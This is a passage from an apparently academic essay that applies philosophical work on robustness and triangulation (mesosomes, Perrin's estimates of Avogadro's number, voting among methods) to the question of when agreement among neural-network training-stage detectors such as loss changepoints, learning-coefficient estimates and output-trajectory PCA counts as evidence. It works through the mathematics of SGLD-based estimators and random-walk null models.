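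Nanninga remembers colleagues at conferences reacting to his finding with disbelief and sometimes outspoken hostility. He ended his 1971 paper with a mild call for care that softened his real opinion. Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, dates the retraction of the discovery of mesosomes to the late 1970s and early 1980s, about a decade after Nanninga's first results.

Stegenga and Menon attribute the false agreement to a shared technique for preparing the samples. Fitz-James had varied his fixatives, but all were chemical and could damage membranes in similar ways. This explains the reported sighting in living bacteria less well.

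The historian Nicolas Rasmussen presented the episode as a failure of robustness, because for fifteen years micrographs from a variety of preparations had supported the mesosome, an artefact. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replied that the more robust body of data eventually went against the mesosome, and that microscopists were right to use robustness to reach their verdict. Hudson thinks they were persuaded less by the range of evidence than by the one kind of preparation they considered most reliable. On any of these readings, evidence from cells that had not been chemically fixed settled the matter, and more evidence from fixed cells would not have done so.

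Scientists rejected the earlier evidence for mesosomes because it came from chemically fixed cells, but this left open whether some bacteria have such membrane folds. *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (2026) reports similar folds in another bacterium. Its images come from rapidly frozen cells, so the objection to chemical fixation does not apply.

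A conclusion can be true even when the evidence for it shares a weak point. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could change one type of bacterium into another, but they had run every test on material isolated in the same way. Critics objected that this material might contain up to 5% protein that the chemical tests would miss, and that the protein might be the true cause. Stegenga and Menon count this as a failure of independence too, although the hypothesis turned out to be right.

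### Independence from particular errors

Any two methods have something in common, so a criterion for independence has to pick out the shared features that matter. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, do this by treating triangulation as a way of controlling for particular errors. On this view, methods are independent to the extent that their characteristic errors and biases are independent. Scientists infer from data that a phenomenon exists, and they also use phenomena to test theories. Kuorikoski and Marchionni apply triangulation to the first inference, where the worry is that something other than the phenomenon produced the data.

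On this account too, whether two methods are independent depends on the claim being tested. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks the currents that pass between neurons. The two are largely independent as evidence that a brain area is active, but not as evidence about the area's cognitive function, because both then rely on the same hypotheses about where functions are located.

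It also answers the complaint that nobody can check every background assumption. Kuorikoski and Marchionni point out that any two experiments depend on oxygen, because experimenters have to breathe, and that no one worries about this. Methods need to be independent only with respect to plausible causes of variation that researchers might mistake for the phenomenon.

Researchers can often learn about such causes by experiment, even when their theory of the instrument is poor. Many neuroscientists distrusted fMRI while the physics of its signal was unclear. They accepted it after experimenters electrically stimulated a macaque's brain and showed that the stimulation was reliably connected to the images. Hacking's metal grid provides a similar check. Its makers draw the letters at a large scale and shrink them photographically, so they know what a good microscope should show.

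The account is limited because researchers can only check for errors they have thought of. Varying the fixative was a sensible way to check for errors specific to each chemical, but it did not test for errors common to chemical fixation in general. To address this limit, Kuorikoski and Marchionni propose varying as many relevant causal features as possible, in the hope of also catching unknown errors.

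### Brown's pollen and Perrin's number

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains suspended in water kept moving. He ruled out currents and evaporation as causes. Pollen from other plants also moved, and so did powdered minerals, which ruled out a cause peculiar to the large, cylindrical grains he had first studied or to living matter. The motion persisted when later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, though it varied with the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. Einstein explained it in 1905 as the effect of molecules in the liquid striking the particles, and the physicist Jean Perrin used the series of experiments to argue that the cause lay in the liquid.

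Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that experiments like Brown's were not independent in any of the usual probabilistic senses. If the motion came from a vital force in pollen, seeing it in one species would make it more likely in the next. But the experiments were still diverse in the way the argument needed. On his account, a new method adds the right kind of diversity if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier methods had not. We should expect the new method to produce the result if the favoured hypothesis is true, and not to produce it if the rival is true.

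Suppose that, after motion has been observed in the first pollens, only two explanations remain, molecular motion and a vital force, and they are equally probable. Both make motion in another pollen 95% likely, so observing it leaves the odds even. In powdered stone, motion is 95% likely if molecules cause it but only 5% likely if a vital force does, so observing it raises the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of molecules. Stone is a useful test because, unlike pollen, it is unlikely to move if a vital force is the cause, even if everything else about the experiment stays the same.

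Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that this is good reasoning but don't regard changing the pollen as a model case of triangulation, because it controls only for errors tied to the kind of particle. They prefer the example of Perrin's whole set of methods for determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Schupbach counts thirteen distinct methods. Scientists have derived the number from Brownian motion, radioactive decay, the radiation of hot bodies and electrochemistry, among other phenomena. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that agreement among such different methods would be miraculous if matter were not made of molecules.

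Perrin's case differed from the mesosome mainly in how many methods a single likely error could affect. A badly prepared suspension could spoil an estimate from Brownian motion, but it would not affect one from radioactive decay. Chemical fixation could produce the same false structure under every microscope. The two cases also differed in what counted as agreement. Microscopists only had to agree that a structure was present, and one kind of damage was enough to make them do so. Perrin's methods had to yield roughly the same number through different calculations, so a shared error would have had to distort each result by a similar factor to produce agreement.

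Like Perrin's methods, training detectors yield a number, which in their case is the step at which a boundary falls. But the comparison is misleading if the possible source of error is a disturbance to the run, because a disturbance can make every detector mark the same step.

### Agreement that nobody can explain

Schupbach intended his account to cover theoretical models as well as experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts it for cases like Brownian motion but argues that it fails for models with incompatible assumptions. Her example is a pair of climate models that represent clouds differently but agree that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 2 °C. The favoured explanation for their agreement has to be that the warming figure is correct and that both models are adequate for finding it, rather than right by luck. A researcher who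 thinks the difference in clouds matters must hold that at most one model is adequate, so this explanation can't be true. If the researcher thinks the difference doesn't matter, the models were bound to agree, and the second one can't rule anything out.

Harris compares these positions to questioning people in two rooms about a murder. In Room A, at most one person saw it, and the others can only guess or lie. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to the same answer. Once one person in Room B has answered, agreement from the others adds no evidence. Agreement in Room A is valuable, even though at most one person there can be naming the culprit from having seen the crime.

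Suppose Room A holds one truthful witness and three people who guess at random among five equally likely suspects. When the first person names a suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 20% to 40%. It rises to 60%, 80% and finally 100% as the others name the same suspect. Agreement can therefore count as evidence in ways other than ruling out rival explanations one by one.

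Harris also claims that Schupbach's account fails for a researcher who is unsure which room they are in, because it fails in each room. This inference looks doubtful. Such a researcher gives some probability to both models being adequate, and some to the first result being an artefact of how the first model treats clouds. A matching result from the second model favours the hypothesis that both are adequate, so it discriminates between the two hypotheses in the way Schupbach requires.

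Her criticism doesn't apply directly to training detectors, which measure an actual training run and need not make incompatible assumptions about it. But they do risk the problem in Room B. A second detector adds no evidence if the mathematics or the settings guarantee that it will respond together with the first.

### Disagreement, and voting among doubtful methods

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, makes the more practical objection that agreement is uncommon. He thinks it looks common because philosophers study science's greatest successes. Usually, methods give conflicting results, or results in such different terms that nobody knows how to compare them.

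His example is the spread of influenza. Clinicians tended to believe that it needed close contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it unless they had given close care. Other scientists thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, some animal studies and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Both sides had several kinds of evidence, and there was no accepted method for combining them. Advice to gather more varied evidence doesn't help much here, because the conflict comes from that variety.

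Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that researchers can still weigh conflicting evidence if they have grounds for trusting some methods more than others, and that otherwise they should suspend judgement. Results from training detectors are easier to compare because they are all given in training steps. But disagreements between detectors remain a problem, because a researcher who reports only the boundaries where they coincide has selected evidence because it agrees.

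Stegenga also notes that scientists often calibrate new techniques to old ones, which makes the techniques less independent. Two detectors would become less independent in the same way if someone adjusted the smoothing or thresholds of one until it reproduced the boundaries found by the other.

In *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016) argue more optimistically for combining methods that nobody fully trusts. Their inspiration is the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who estimated household incomes in Philadelphia in the 1890s. He had four sources: what families told him, average pay in their occupations, the families' estimates of working time lost, and the appearance of their homes. He doubted all four, and based each estimate on at least three of them.

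Heesen and colleagues treat this as a vote. In one of their examples, a researcher has three methods for answering a question with four possible answers. One method is always right and the other two guess at random, but the researcher doesn't know which is which. Choosing a method at random gives the right answer half the time, while taking the most popular answer, breaking ties at random, gives it 9 times in 16. They prove that in cases like this, voting is never worse than choosing a method at random, however many useless methods there are.

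The proof assumes that the methods err independently, and Heesen and colleagues leave correlated error for later work. If the two useless methods in their example always made the same guess, they would outvote the good one whenever that guess was wrong. Voting would then succeed only a quarter of the time, half as often as choosing a method at random.

They suggest that researchers count two methods as one if they suspect the two would almost always give the same answer. This is safe when the methods share their errors, but two accurate methods with separate errors will also agree almost always, and merging them would throw away good evidence.

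### A test for training detectors

The most useful of these ideas for detecting training stages are Kuorikoski and Marchionni's focus on particular errors and Schupbach's attention to the rival explanations that remain. With both, researchers can ask which detector would avoid each error that could produce a spurious boundary, rather than whether the detectors are independent in general.

To apply this test, a researcher starts with a definite claim, such as that learning changed pace at a given step or that a circuit formed there, and lists what else could have produced the detectors' marks if the claim were false. For each alternative, the researcher looks for a detector that probably would not have marked that step if the alternative had been the only cause. If such a detector marks the step anyway, the alternative becomes less plausible. The detectors' agreement can't rule out an alternative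 that would have led all of them to mark the step.

No single detector has to exclude every error, since different detectors may exclude different ones. But each must be more likely to fire at a real boundary than in response to the error it is supposed to exclude. Researchers also need evidence that the error does not trigger the detector, preferably from a training run in which the error is present and the boundary is known to be absent. If no detector passes this test for a particular error, researchers need a method that avoids that error, as freeze-fracture avoided chemical fixation.

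## What the loss, the learning coefficient and the output trajectory have in common mathematically

To judge which disturbances would trigger one detector but not another, a researcher has to know how each detector's result depends on the network's outputs and weights.

### From outputs to loss

The link is simplest for squared error, the loss in the regression experiments of Hoogland and colleagues. For a fixed set of inputs, the network's outputs form one long list of numbers, F, and the correct answers form a list of the same length, Y. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per output, and the loss ℓ is the squared distance between the two points, up to a constant factor. Hoogland and colleagues set this out in an appendix to their 2024 version. Training moves F through this space, and trajectory PCA plots its path, whereas the loss measures only how far F is from Y.

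If the outputs move with velocity dF/dt, the loss changes at the rate

dℓ/dt = 2 (F − Y) · dF/dt.

The dot denotes an inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The list F − Y is the residual, the error that remains on each output. If the outputs stop changing, dF/dt is zero and the loss is flat. But the loss can also be flat while the outputs change, because the inner product is zero whenever F − Y and dF/dt are at right angles. For example, suppose a network has two outputs and a target of (0, 0). If the outputs move along the unit circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), both predictions change by 1 but the loss stays at 1 throughout.

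The same rule applies to sudden changes. The outputs don't jump, so if the loss and the outputs are measured on the same inputs, the slope of the loss can jump, making a sharp changepoint, only when the outputs' velocity jumps too. A jump in velocity doesn't always bend the path. If the outputs are heading straight for the target and their speed suddenly halves, the loss slope also halves, which makes a changepoint, but the path stays straight because its shape doesn't depend on speed. Forms are features of that shape, so a pure change of speed produces none, apart from small effects of the smoothing that Hoogland and colleagues apply across checkpoints. A turn at right angles to the residual bends the path but leaves the loss slope at that step unchanged. Only a turn towards or away from the target changes both the path's shape and the loss slope.

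If training follows the gradient exactly, the outputs can't change while the loss stays flat. The gradient is a list g that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. For squared error, each entry is twice the inner product of the residual with the rate at which the outputs change as that weight increases. In gradient flow, an idealised form of training, each weight moves at the rate −gᵢ, so the loss falls at the rate Σgᵢ², the sum of the squared entries. If the loss is flat, every entry must be zero, so the weights stop moving and the outputs stay fixed on every possible input. In real training, the outputs can change at constant loss because training uses random batches, carries over part of each step into the next, and often shrinks the weights slightly. Researchers also usually plot the loss on test data, a loss that training doesn't reduce directly, so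 the plotted loss can stay flat while the outputs change.

In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the outputs stay for a while at almost the same distance from the point in output space that defines a form, while the test loss keeps falling smoothly. The loss can keep falling because that point isn't the target. The 2024 version proposed forms as the general sign of a milestone in training, instead of moments when the loss or the outputs stop changing. A form near a loss changepoint is therefore more than a restatement of the changepoint, although a disturbance that turns the outputs towards the target would produce both.

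### Cross-entropy, separate inputs and discarded components

Language models train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. If p is the list of probabilities, y is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and z is the list of logits, then the loss on that token changes at the rate (p − y) · dz/dt. This is again an error multiplied by an output velocity, so the loss still stops changing when the logits do.

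The logits can now move with little or no effect on the loss. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Movement also matters less once a prediction is good. With a vocabulary of two tokens, raising the correct logit by 1 lowers the loss by 0.38 from an even start, but by only 0.006 if the model already gave the correct token a probability of 0.99. Trajectory PCA gives both movements equal weight, so it can show a large swing in confident predictions that barely changes the loss. There is also no finite target point, because the loss on a token approaches zero only as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows without limit.

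The detectors also use different inputs. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran trajectory PCA on logits at 10,000 positions, each from a different text. They set aside a million lines of text for LLC estimation and used the first 100,000 of these as the validation set, so the data for the LLC and the validation loss overlap. For the regression model, they ran PCA on all the network's outputs for 1,024 input sequences. The network outputs 80 numbers per sequence, only 8 of which enter the loss, so the other 72 can change without directly affecting it.

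Separate inputs protect against the quirks of a particular sample, but they protect less against a disturbance to the weights, since the same weights produce the outputs on every input. For example, training does not directly target the 72 unscored numbers, but they change whenever it changes the weights they depend on.

Projection weakens the link further. The three principal components that Hoogland and colleagues kept account for about 78% of the variation in outputs, in both the language model and the regression model. A projection can stay constant while the outputs change in the discarded directions, although it must stop changing if the outputs do. The 78% is a figure for the whole run, which large early movements can dominate, so it need not hold at any particular step. At a given step, all the movement that lowers the loss could be in the discarded directions.

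### How researchers estimate the LLC

The standard estimator comes from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. For a checkpoint w\*, it is

LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss of sampled nearby weights − loss at w\*).

The formula is derived from the Bayesian score of a solution, which is roughly n times its loss plus its LLC times log n. Subtracting n times the loss and dividing by log n would leave the LLC. Nobody can compute the score exactly for a large network, but Watanabe found that it is approximately n times the average loss over weights drawn from a flattened posterior, in which each example counts only β = 1/log n times as much as usual. Substituting this approximation for the score gives the formula.

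The formula gives the right values in simple cases. Suppose a sampler draws each weight setting with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). A weight in which the loss is quadratic then adds an average of 1/(2nβ) to the loss, whatever the curvature, because the sampler stays closer to the minimum when the loss rises more steeply. A weight in which the loss is quartic adds 1/(4nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives one half and one quarter, which match the theoretical contributions of such weights.

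To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. It starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly changes the weights by

(ε/2) × [−nβ × (gradient of the loss on a batch) + γ × (w\* − w)] + random noise of variance ε,

where ε is the step size. The gradient pulls the weights downhill, the noise spreads them out, and the middle term, of strength γ, pulls them back towards the checkpoint like an elastic tether. The theory calls for sampling inside a small ball around a minimum. A hard boundary is awkward to enforce in millions of dimensions, so the tether stands in for it. To save computation, Lau and colleagues reuse the batch losses that the sampler has already computed instead of evaluating each sample on all the data.

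The tether changes what the estimator measures. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, a quadratic weight no longer contributes one half but

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

This contribution is close to one half only if nβh is much larger than γ. With nβ = 20, γ = 100 and h = 15, it is 0.375. If the basin's curvature falls to a tenth of that, the contribution falls to 0.115, even though the true LLC hasn't changed. Lau and colleagues prove that the true LLC also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. But measuring the weight in units one-tenth as large divides its curvature by 100, and if γ stays at 100, the contribution drops from 0.375 to 0.015.

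The size of this effect depends on γ/nβ, the curvature at which the tether halves a weight's contribution. Researchers have used very different values of this ratio. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, whose layers multiply into a single matrix. At the other extreme, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives settings for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights.

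| Study | Network | nβ | γ | γ/nβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Larger deep linear networks | 72,000 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Carroll and colleagues | Regression transformers | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Regression transformer | 66.7 | 13.3 | 0.2 |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Two-layer language model | 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 |
| *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* | Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 30 |

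The rows aren't strictly comparable, because curvature depends on the units of the loss and the weights. Still, the estimates span more than six orders of magnitude, so different studies describe the loss surface at very different scales.

Part of the range comes from nβ. Lau and colleagues set it to n/log n. Hoogland and colleagues replace n with the number of examples in one batch, which gives 21.7 for 100 texts. They do this because a large nβ requires tiny steps, at which the gradient outweighs the random noise and the sampler needs longer chains to explore.

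*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim in choosing γ, the tether strength, as sampling a region large enough to capture the minimum but too small to include its neighbours. Lau and colleagues warn that too strong a tether overwhelms the gradient and makes the sampler insensitive to the landscape, and they suggest values between 1 and 10 for troublesome cases. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) cites their recommendations but uses 10,000. Its estimates vary by less than 5% across five runs at each of three checkpoints, but a strong tether would make them repeatable even if the sampler explored poorly.

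Even near a true minimum, then, the estimated curve can move when the LLC doesn't, and it can also blur a sharp change. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) examines a case in which the true coefficient has only two possible values, one if the surface the data lie on is flat and another if it is curved. As a bump on that surface grew, the estimate rose smoothly. With a wide bump, it passed the flat-surface value at a height of about 0.1. With a narrow bump, it stayed near that value until the height reached about 1. Both the gradual rise and its timing came from the estimator. If such a bump grew slowly during training, the estimated curve would show the change when the sampler became able to detect it, rather than when the true coefficient changed.

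### The subtracted baseline

The LLC estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint from the loss at each sampled point nearby. If all these losses fall by the same amount, the estimate doesn't change, so a falling loss doesn't by itself raise or lower the LLC estimate.

Longer sampling averages out errors in the sampled losses, but an error in the baseline remains in every difference, and the formula multiplies it by nβ. With nβ at 21.7, a baseline that is 0.01 too high lowers the estimate by about 0.22. An error of about 0.07 would account for the whole change of −1.57 that Hoogland and colleagues report for stage LM3 of their language model.

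The baseline's precision depends on the implementation. Lau and colleagues' published procedure computes it on the full dataset. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), a study of how accurate such samplers are, uses the loss on the chain's first batch. If texts' average losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, a baseline computed on 100 texts has a standard error of 0.05, which contributes a standard error of about 1.1 to the estimate when nβ is 21.7.

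A shared term can create a correlation between otherwise unrelated quantities. Karl Pearson called this spurious correlation in 1897, when he showed that dividing two unrelated measurements by the same third one makes the quotients correlate. Subtraction has the same effect. If A and X are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between X and A − X is −0.71. Medical researchers call the problem mathematical coupling. It arises when they compare patients' initial readings with the change after treatment, because any error in the initial reading enters both.

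The loss and the LLC estimate have this structure, with the loss as X. An error that raised the measured loss would lower the estimate, but only to the extent that the plotted loss and the baseline contain the same error. If the loss on individual texts has a standard deviation of 0.5, a test loss averaged over 100,000 texts has a standard error of only 0.0016. Even if the baseline shared all of that error, the estimate would move by just 0.03. This coupling matters if a researcher plots the loss and computes the baseline from the same small batch, and it is easy to avoid by using more data.

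Hoogland and colleagues also reset the random seed before each checkpoint, so the sampler uses the same batches and random noise every time. This makes sense for comparing checkpoints. Suppose again that a single-batch baseline has a standard error of 0.05. With fresh texts at each checkpoint, the baseline error alone would give the difference between two estimates a standard error of about 1.5. That would fall to about 0.2 if the texts were the same and the baseline errors at the two checkpoints had a correlation of 0.98.

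But the smoothness of the resulting curve is weak evidence that it is accurate. An error common to all checkpoints shifts the whole curve without making it less smooth. The remaining error changes slowly as the network learns, so it can look like a trend or a plateau. Researchers can expose this error by recomputing the whole curve with other seeds. Hoogland and colleagues did this for a regression model and found a noisier curve of the same overall shape, with a noticeable difference mainly towards the end of training. Agreement between neighbouring checkpoints that share a seed can't replace this check, because those checkpoints also share sampling errors.

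### The gradient term away from a minimum

A more serious coupling arises because checkpoints in the middle of training are usually not at a minimum of the loss. If the loss slopes at the checkpoint, the sampler drifts downhill to weights with a lower loss than the baseline, which lowers the estimated learning coefficient.

A Gaussian approximation shows by how much. Suppose that near the checkpoint the loss is quadratic, with curvature hᵢ and gradient gᵢ along direction i. Once the sampler has settled, its weights follow a bell curve along each direction. The variance is 1/(nβhᵢ + γ), and the centre lies a distance nβgᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ) downhill from the checkpoint. Averaging the loss over this distribution, subtracting the baseline and multiplying by nβ gives

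LLC estimate ≈ ½ Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ) − ½(nβ)² Σ gᵢ²(nβhᵢ + 2γ)/(nβhᵢ + γ)².

The curvature sum is the count of weights in use, modified by the tether. The other sum arises only when the loss has a slope at the checkpoint, so it is zero at a minimum.

With a single direction, nβ = 20, h = 15 and γ = 100, the estimate is 0.375 when g = 0 and 0.219 when g = 0.5. The curvature is 15 in both cases, so the true geometry is the same and only the checkpoint's position relative to the minimum differs. Once g exceeds about 0.77, the estimate is negative, which a true LLC cannot be. Lau and colleagues list a checkpoint that isn't near a minimum among the causes of negative estimates. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) likewise takes a negative value to mean that the sampler spent much of its time at lower loss than the checkpoint, which is therefore not a minimum.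 A positive estimate doesn't show that the checkpoint is at a minimum, since 0.219 looks plausible even though g = 0.5.

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate Σgᵢ², so the quantity that sets the slope of the loss curve also enters the LLC estimate. In the example with one direction, the relation is exact:

LLC estimate = 0.375 + 0.625 × (slope of the loss).

As the network settles into this bowl, the loss slope rises from a negative value towards zero, and the LLC estimate rises and levels off with it. A researcher would see the LLC curve plateau once the loss had stopped bending and might count this as two detectors agreeing, even though the degeneracy never changed. A model that learns two things at different speeds is enough to produce this pattern in a complete training run.

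Under gradient flow, the velocity of the outputs depends on the same gradient. It is minus the sum, over all weights, of gᵢ times the effect of that weight on the outputs. When the gradient shrinks, the outputs slow down, the loss curve flattens and the downward error in the LLC estimate disappears, whether or not the network has reorganised itself. Whether the outputs also change direction, and so produce a form, depends on which parts of the gradient shrink first.

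With many directions, the loss slope and the estimate are less tightly related. Each squared gradient component has a weight of 1 in the loss slope, but its weight in the estimate depends on the curvature. At the example's values, that weight is 4 along a flat direction and 0.625 along a direction of curvature 15. A drop in the gradient along high-curvature directions can therefore flatten the loss curve while barely changing the estimate. For the two-layer language model's settings, the largest possible weight is about 4.7 if no curvature is negative, so a fall of 0.33 in the squared gradient could raise the estimate by up to 1.6. Finding out whether the gradient's contribution was that large in practice would require measuring the gradient at each checkpoint.

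### What the approximation leaves out

The formula assumes a quadratic loss, so it describes ordinary directions better than highly degenerate ones, which matter most to the LLC. It also assumes that the sampler has had time to settle, which takes about 2/(εγ) steps along a flat direction. For the two-layer language model, with ε at 0.001 and γ at 100, settling takes about 20 steps, well within the chain's 200. For Pythia-6.9B, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* reports chains of 100 steps with ε at 0.0001 or 0.00001, for which settling takes about 67 or 667 steps respectively.

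A chain that is too short still picks up the gradient. If all directions are far from settled after T steps, the same quadratic approximation gives

LLC estimate ≈ (nβεT/4) × (Σhᵢ − nβ Σgᵢ²).

Each squared component now has the same weight, and their sum is exactly the rate at which the loss falls under gradient flow. Stopping early therefore makes the coupling more direct, but it also makes the estimate a measure of total curvature, which the true LLC does not depend on. There is some evidence that the estimates of Hoogland and colleagues reflect more than total curvature. In their regression model, the curvature began to fall around step 20,000 while the LLC estimate continued to rise. Either a growing number of weights in use or a shrinking gradient could explain this difference.

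Noise from random batches can push the sampler to higher losses, which raises the estimate of the learning coefficient. During training, this noise also keeps the network slightly above the bottom of a valley in the loss, even after it has stopped making progress. The gradient there is not zero, so the estimate comes out too low by an amount that depends on the batch size and the learning rate.

A change in the learning rate can also affect the detectors differently. If the rate halves at some step, the loss curve bends because the loss begins to fall half as fast. The LLC estimate doesn't jump, because halving the rate doesn't change the gradient or curvature at that checkpoint. Without noise, the outputs continue along the same path at half speed. With noisy batches, the smaller steps also let the network move closer to the valley floor, which lowers the loss, shrinks the gradient and can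 change the direction of the output path. A change in the learning rate is therefore a source of shared error mainly because it changes the effect of noise.

Hoogland and colleagues trained with Adam and a variant of it, optimisers that divide each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. If the step for weight i is gᵢ divided by sᵢ, the loss falls at a rate proportional to Σgᵢ²/sᵢ. The gradient still enters both the loss slope and the estimate, but its components are scaled differently in each, so the linear relation no longer holds. For the language model, they also used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Training can then settle where this pull balances the gradient, leaving the gradient term in the estimate at the end of the run.

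*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) finds a similar mix of influences in an experiment on a toy loss of u²v². The measurements neither rose nor fell consistently as the tether tightened. The tether's effect depended on the slope at the starting point, the step size and incomplete exploration. The paper fixes one tether scale in advance and also reports results at others, rather than choosing a favourable scale after seeing the results. The same rule would help with stage boundaries, since tuning γ until the plateaus line up with the loss curve creates some of the agreement.

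### How accurate the estimates are

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 version that using the estimator away from minima goes further than the theory supports, but they argue that it works in practice. Lau and colleagues recovered the right value from trained networks that were only near a minimum, estimates in a study of small autoencoders were reliable throughout training, and Hoogland and colleagues' own estimates were stable once the tether was strong enough.

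The estimate's stability is weak support, because the tether produces it. Partway through training, the loss usually curves downwards in some directions, and without the tether the sampler would keep moving further along them. In the quadratic approximation, the sampler settles as long as γ is larger than nβ times the steepest downward curvature. For the two-layer language model, this holds when that curvature is below 4.6. The estimate is then finite and repeatable, but it still includes the gradient term, along with negative contributions from the directions that curve downwards.

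The accuracy tests are better evidence, though they apply to a different situation. A formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the true LLC of a deep linear network. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates tracked this formula for networks of up to 100 million weights, and that the estimates remained accurate when they trained the network for 50,000 steps instead of placing it exactly at a minimum. But after 50,000 steps a network has a small gradient, and their tether was far too weak to distort the result.

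Hitchcock and Hoogland made the test stricter by calculating the true LLC at two kinds of optimal points in the same network. The network computes the same function at both kinds, but the LLC differs. This confirms that the LLC contains information that the loss and the outputs do not. Two checkpoints could have identical outputs on every input and still differ in how many ways their weights can change without increasing the loss.

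They also found that plain SGLD, the sampler Hoogland and colleagues used, was accurate at typical optimal points but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. If the same bias holds in transformers, it would exaggerate falls in the LLC as a network becomes more degenerate. At step sizes where SGLD's average error was near zero, a significant share of its runs diverged. A version that scales each weight's step to the typical size of its gradient was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also ranked networks by LLC more reliably, which is what matters for a curve over training. In a four-layer language model, where the true values are unknown, the scaled version gave consistent curves for individual attention heads and plain SGLD did not. Plain SGLD could also return plausible but wrong values without warning.

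More recent work, including *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, has adopted the scaled sampler. This reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the gradient term, which would remain even with perfect sampling. Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare estimates with true values only at exact optima, where that term is zero. They also show that the standard proofs that SGLD converges rest on assumptions that fail for deep linear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) avoids sampling and instead gives an algorithm that computes the exact value for any polynomial loss in two weights. This provides more known cases for calibrating samplers, but again only at minima, and only for tiny models.

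*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* comes closest to a theoretical reply. It considers a simplified version of the data that keeps the dominant patterns and discards the fine detail. The paper proves that if the model's loss and gradient hardly differ between the two versions, the LLC estimates can't differ much either. A checkpoint that isn't a minimum of the full loss may still be close to a minimum of the simplified one, and the estimate then describes the geometry of the simplified loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* allows similar reasoning, noting that the estimate makes sense near a minimum of whatever loss the sampler uses, even if the network was trained on a different one.

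This reply works for small gradients. If the checkpoint is a minimum of the simplified loss, its gradient on the full loss can't exceed the small difference between the two, and the Gaussian formula also gives a small error in that case. The reply doesn't help when the network is descending quickly, which is when the loss curve is steepest. The proof also requires the loss surface to have no curvature above γ/nβ. This limit is 30 at the Pythia settings and would be 4.6 at the settings for the two-layer language model, while the paper cites a small image network whose largest curvature was about 150.

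Another way to avoid the coupling to the loss slope is to replace the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of nearby weights whose outputs stay close to the checkpoint's own, whether or not those outputs are correct. The difference in outputs is zero at the checkpoint itself, so every checkpoint is a minimum of that difference and the gradient there vanishes. The paper presents this as a way to study networks far from a minimum of the loss without an "ad-hoc localizing term". A detector built on this measure would still depend on the network's outputs.

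Researchers who keep the standard estimator can at least check for the coupling by recording the gradient at each checkpoint and testing whether a plateau remains when they vary γ. Along flat directions the gradient term is (nβ)²g²/γ, so doubling γ halves it, although the curvature sum also changes. A more direct check is to copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly at a very low learning rate until its gradient is close to zero, and estimate the LLC there. If the plateau disappears, the slope of the loss probably produced it, unless the extra training moved the network to a different solution.

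## Agreement in models and random processes that have no structural change

The probability s that something other than a real boundary sets off every detector at once limits how much evidence their agreement can provide. To estimate s, researchers need runs known to have no boundary. They can get these from a null model, a process known to lack the feature being sought, so any detection is a false alarm.

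Testing each detector separately does not show how often the detectors agree when there is no structural change. An LLC plateau and a form that each appear near a given step in 10% of null runs will coincide in 1% of runs if they appear independently, but in 10% if they always appear together. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by applying every detector to the same null runs and counting the coincidences.

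### Turning points in random walks

The simplest null model for an output trajectory is a random walk, which takes each step in a random direction and has no goal or stages. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what principal component analysis (PCA) does to such a walk when it has far more dimensions than steps. Each new step is then nearly at right angles to all earlier ones, so the squared distance between two points on the walk depends almost entirely on how many steps separate them. All such walks therefore have nearly the same shape, and their PCA plots look nearly the same.

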